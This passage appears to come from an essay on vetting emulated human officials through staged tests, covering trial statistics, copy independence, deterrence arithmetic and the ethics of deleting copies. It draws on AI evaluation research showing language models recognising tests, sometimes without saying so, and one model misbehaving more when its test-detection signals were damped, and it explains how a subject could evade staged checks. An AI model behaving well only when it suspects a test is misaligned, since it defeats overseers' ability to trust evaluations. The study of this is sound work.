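If an official fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An official who failed 1 percent of the time would get through 300 trials only about one time in twenty.

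Even a 1 percent rate can produce many failures if the opportunities are frequent. If an official meets a serious temptation once a subjective week, at *k* = 1,000 she would meet 52,000 in a calendar year.

| Clean trials | Failure rate not ruled out | Failures this would allow in a calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | up to 10% | 5,200 |
| 300 | up to 1% | 520 |
| 3,000 | up to 0.1% | 52 |
| 300,000 | up to 0.001% | about 1 every two years |

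These are upper limits, and her true failure rate could be zero. The record alone cannot establish that.

One failure in 300 would raise the limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, so it matters a lot what the examiners count as a failure. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) faced this question in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether four AI language models would sabotage AI safety research. An automated grader flagged a small share of cases. Human reviewers read some of these and judged all of those they read to be false alarms, mostly because the model had given reasonable grounds for doing the task in a less than ideal way. The reviewers were probably right, but examiners who want their official to pass will be tempted to dismiss a real failure as a false alarm.

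### Why copies are not independent trials

The formula assumes independent trials, but trials on copies of one mind in the same situation are not independent. If 300 copies start from the same saved state and meet the same stranger with the same envelope of cash, they will all do nearly the same thing. If the software runs identically each time, they will do exactly the same thing, and the examiners will have only one trial's worth of evidence.

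Varying the situations helps only as far as they differ. If the examiners write ten scenes with 30 small variations of each, and the official responds the same way to every variation of a scene, the examiners have only ten independent trials. A clean record then rules out only failure rates above 26 percent.

Even 300 very different scenes would include only situations the examiners had thought of. Life in office would include others, and each year's grudges and favors would affect the next year's decisions. An official's copies might all refuse bribes from strangers in those scenes, but she might later bend a rule for a colleague who had helped her through a bad decade that none of the copies had experienced.

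Examiners could try to measure the hazard, the chance per year that an official goes bad, by running copies through a simulated term of office. If 300 copies each served ten simulated years and none went bad, the hazard would probably be below about 0.1 percent a year. No human program has managed to measure its hazard. With the copies running in parallel at *k* = 1,000, or a thousand times human speed, the experiment would take less than four days. At the prices in the skeptical 2026 memo, about $8,000 per subjective hour, it would cost some $210 billion. The examiners would also have to invent ten years of colleagues, crises and news that an intelligent person would accept as real.

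### Officials who suspect a test

An emulated official would know that examiners test copies of her, because she would have agreed to it. The examiners would have one advantage that the CIA lacked with Ames, because each copy would start with no memory of earlier tests, while the examiners would learn from every one. But a copy might still infer from the scene that it was staged, and change its behavior.

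Language models provide some evidence on whether an emulated official could recognize a test, since researchers also test them in staged situations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests and which from ordinary use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, where 0.50 is guessing. The best model recognized tests about as well as a polygraph detects lies in laboratory studies. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest scored highest.

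Being able to recognize a test when asked is different from thinking of it unprompted. In tests by Souly and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test without being asked in 26.5 percent of cases, or 36.3 percent when it reasoned at length first. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5, its successor in the larger Opus line, did so in 12.7 and 17.1 percent of cases, respectively. When the researchers asked directly, however, the Opus model recognized tests as well as Sonnet did, and slightly better in some settings.

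A model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six models whose internal activity is open to inspection. In all six, a simple statistical probe of that activity distinguished test questions from ordinary ones, with an accuracy index above 0.7 at the best point. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness, and the questions the probe marked as tests had almost no relation to those on which the model mentioned one. Heidari and colleagues also report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the results would have been unreliable.

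The evidence is less settled on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which strengthening or weakening models' sense of being tested changed their safety-related behavior, but the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. It also cites work finding that models that mention a test often behave better. The clearest case may be Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more when Anthropic damped its internal signals for fake or suspicious content, according to a talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

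A language model has read a great deal about how people test language models and has met many tests in training, while an emulated official would have the ordinary experience of a human adult. She might miss textual clues that a model picks up, but be much quicker to sense that a supposed old friend was an actor. The numbers from language models therefore do not transfer to emulated officials. The main lesson that probably does transfer is that reviewers cannot assume an official believed a scene was real because she never questioned it.

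### Making real life resemble the test

The British tests also suggest why some scenes fail. On ordinary programming tasks, the models could barely distinguish the institute's simulation from real use, and the best was right 62 percent of the time in a choice between two. They did much better when the scene gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, and they often remarked that the situation was sensitive and high-stakes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, an abstract presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, similarly reports that suspicion depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic the scene is. For example, a new auditor will find it odd if a stranger offers her ten million dollars, however realistic the examiners have made her office.

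Souly and colleagues note that this would matter less if the same tasks came up equally often in tests and in real use, because a model would then be equally suspicious in both. A government could arrange this by staging temptations for working officials throughout their careers, as some police forces do for their officers. Even a dishonest official would then have a selfish reason to refuse an offer, because she could never be sure it was real.

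How strong a reason depends on the stakes. Let *q* be the share of tempting opportunities that are staged, *G* what she would gain from a real one, and *L* what she would lose if she were caught in a staged one. A purely calculating official is deterred if

*q* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

If a prize is worth as much to an official as the job she would lose if caught, half of her opportunities to take it must be fake to deter her. If the prize is worth nine times as much as her job, 90 percent must be fake. If the prize is control of the state, nearly all must be fake, so the government would have to stage a great many fake opportunities for a coup.

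Her ability to spot staged opportunities makes this worse. Suppose half of all opportunities are staged and she is about as perceptive as the best language model. With an accuracy index of about 0.90, she could recognize 80 percent of the staged ones while mistaking 16 percent of the real ones for staged. An opportunity that seemed real to her would then have only a 19 percent chance of being staged, and a prize worth a quarter as much as her job would be enough to tempt her.

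Staged trials are most useful against small, frequent temptations, such as favors for friends or padded budgets. They are least useful against the single decisive betrayal that people fear most, because an official might attempt it only when she was confident that nobody was testing her. Souly and colleagues give the same caveat about their own clean results. A way to read her intentions directly from the software would help, if anyone develops one.

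Examiners can also spoil the evidence. The automated examiner in the British tests could go back and restart a conversation if the model voiced suspicion, and the researchers acknowledge that it might end up with a conversation in which the model was suspicious but the examiner missed it. With emulations, examiners who restarted every copy that said "this is a test" would be selecting for copies that kept the thought to themselves.

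### The copies as test subjects

Every restart also ends the existence of a copy who may be conscious, and a staged bereavement may cause her real grief. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation named Emma. The company that makes her convinces her that she has escaped, to see what she does with her freedom. It puts her through betrayal, social exclusion and bereavement to check that her goals survive them. When she makes a bad choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tries again. Bradley and Saad count ten ways this plausibly wrongs her, including deception, surveillance, suffering and destruction.

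They consider it reasonable to put the probability that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50 percent or more. They consider it unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter as much as a human's below 1 percent. They argue that even a 1 percent chance would require a justification, since airlines and drinks companies may not impose risks anywhere near that large.

Under Shulman's scheme, a post held by monthly copies at *k* = 1,000 would use 12,000 copies in a calendar year, in addition to those deleted in testing. If there is a 1 percent chance that deleting a copy is as bad as killing a person, the expected number of deaths is 120 a year for a single post. Because the copies are alike, the risk is closer to a 1 percent chance of 12,000 deaths and a 99 percent chance of none.

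Whether deletion is like death is disputed. Shulman notes that on some views of personal identity, replacing an emulation with a copy saved the night before is no worse than waking up with no memory of an evening's drinking. He cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveler's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third thought the traveler survived, or leaned that way, and slightly fewer thought he died. The drinking comparison is fairly persuasive for a copy who has lived for an hour, but much less so for one who has spent a subjective year in office and made friends there.

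Archiving copies instead of deleting them would cost little and make it possible to restart them. Bradley and Saad object that backups reduce wrongful destruction only by multiplying wrongful creation, and ask what would stop someone from eventually destroying the backups. An archive of several thousand officials would also attract thieves. Even so, archiving seems clearly better than deletion while nobody knows whether the copies are conscious, because a mistaken deletion is permanent.

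A government might instead call the deletions self-defense, at least for copies that failed their tests. Bradley and Saad reply that most such copies pose no immediate threat, and that whoever created the danger is in a weak position to claim self-defense. This is a strong objection to deleting a failed copy, since she could be paused, but it does not rule out confining her.

### Whether earlier consent binds a copy

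The best defense of testing copies is that the official agreed to it. Bradley and Saad doubt that Emma's consent could justify her treatment, because nobody could ask her before the process that shaped her and her makers have engineered her attitudes. She also cannot give informed consent while they deceive her, and she changes so much that agreeing at one stage does not guarantee she would agree at the next.

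Some of these objections are weaker for an emulated official. Emma is a blend of thousands of brain scans, so there was no earlier person to ask. But if an official is copied from a particular woman, that woman could read the terms, consult a lawyer and refuse. That mostly answers the first objection, and also the second if nobody has adjusted the copy since the scan.

The objection about deception carries over. The official could agree in general terms to staged situations without knowing when they will come, as people in some psychology experiments do. But the more the government tells her about the kinds of situations it stages, the more easily her copies will recognize them. The government would therefore have to accept somewhat less informed consent or somewhat weaker evidence.

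The hardest question is what should happen if a copy changes her mind. She remembers signing, and presumably still agrees on the morning she starts. Hanson relies on this when he suggests that copies could settle the terms of their lives before anyone creates them. This conflicts with a well-established rule about human subjects. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, holds that a subject must be free to end an experiment that has become unbearable, whatever she agreed to beforehand. A soldier who enlists gives up some of that freedom, but he signs for himself and can expect to come home.

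For Shulman's scheme this is worse than a legal complication, because deletion is meant to remove copies before their values diverge. A copy who still accepts deletion at the end of the month has probably changed little, so deleting her does little for safety. A copy who refuses may have drifted, and she no longer consents. The earlier promise would therefore have to be enforced only against the copies least like the person who made it. A review that treated refusal as proof of unfitness would repeat the problem in Judge Newman's case.

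It seems fair to hold a copy to her predecessor's agreement on mild matters, such as interviews, recorded work or an occasional fake bribe. That agreement should not be enough to permit staged grief or the deletion of a copy who asks to live. A government could offer such a copy retirement, with no powers and no contact with her former staff. Running a retired copy at human speed would cost only about a thousandth as much as running a working one at *k* = 1,000. If copies were replaced every subjective month, 12,000 would become eligible each year, and if all of them accepted, each year's retirees would cost as much to run as 12 working officials. If copies were replaced every subjective year, each year's retirees would cost as much to run as one working official.
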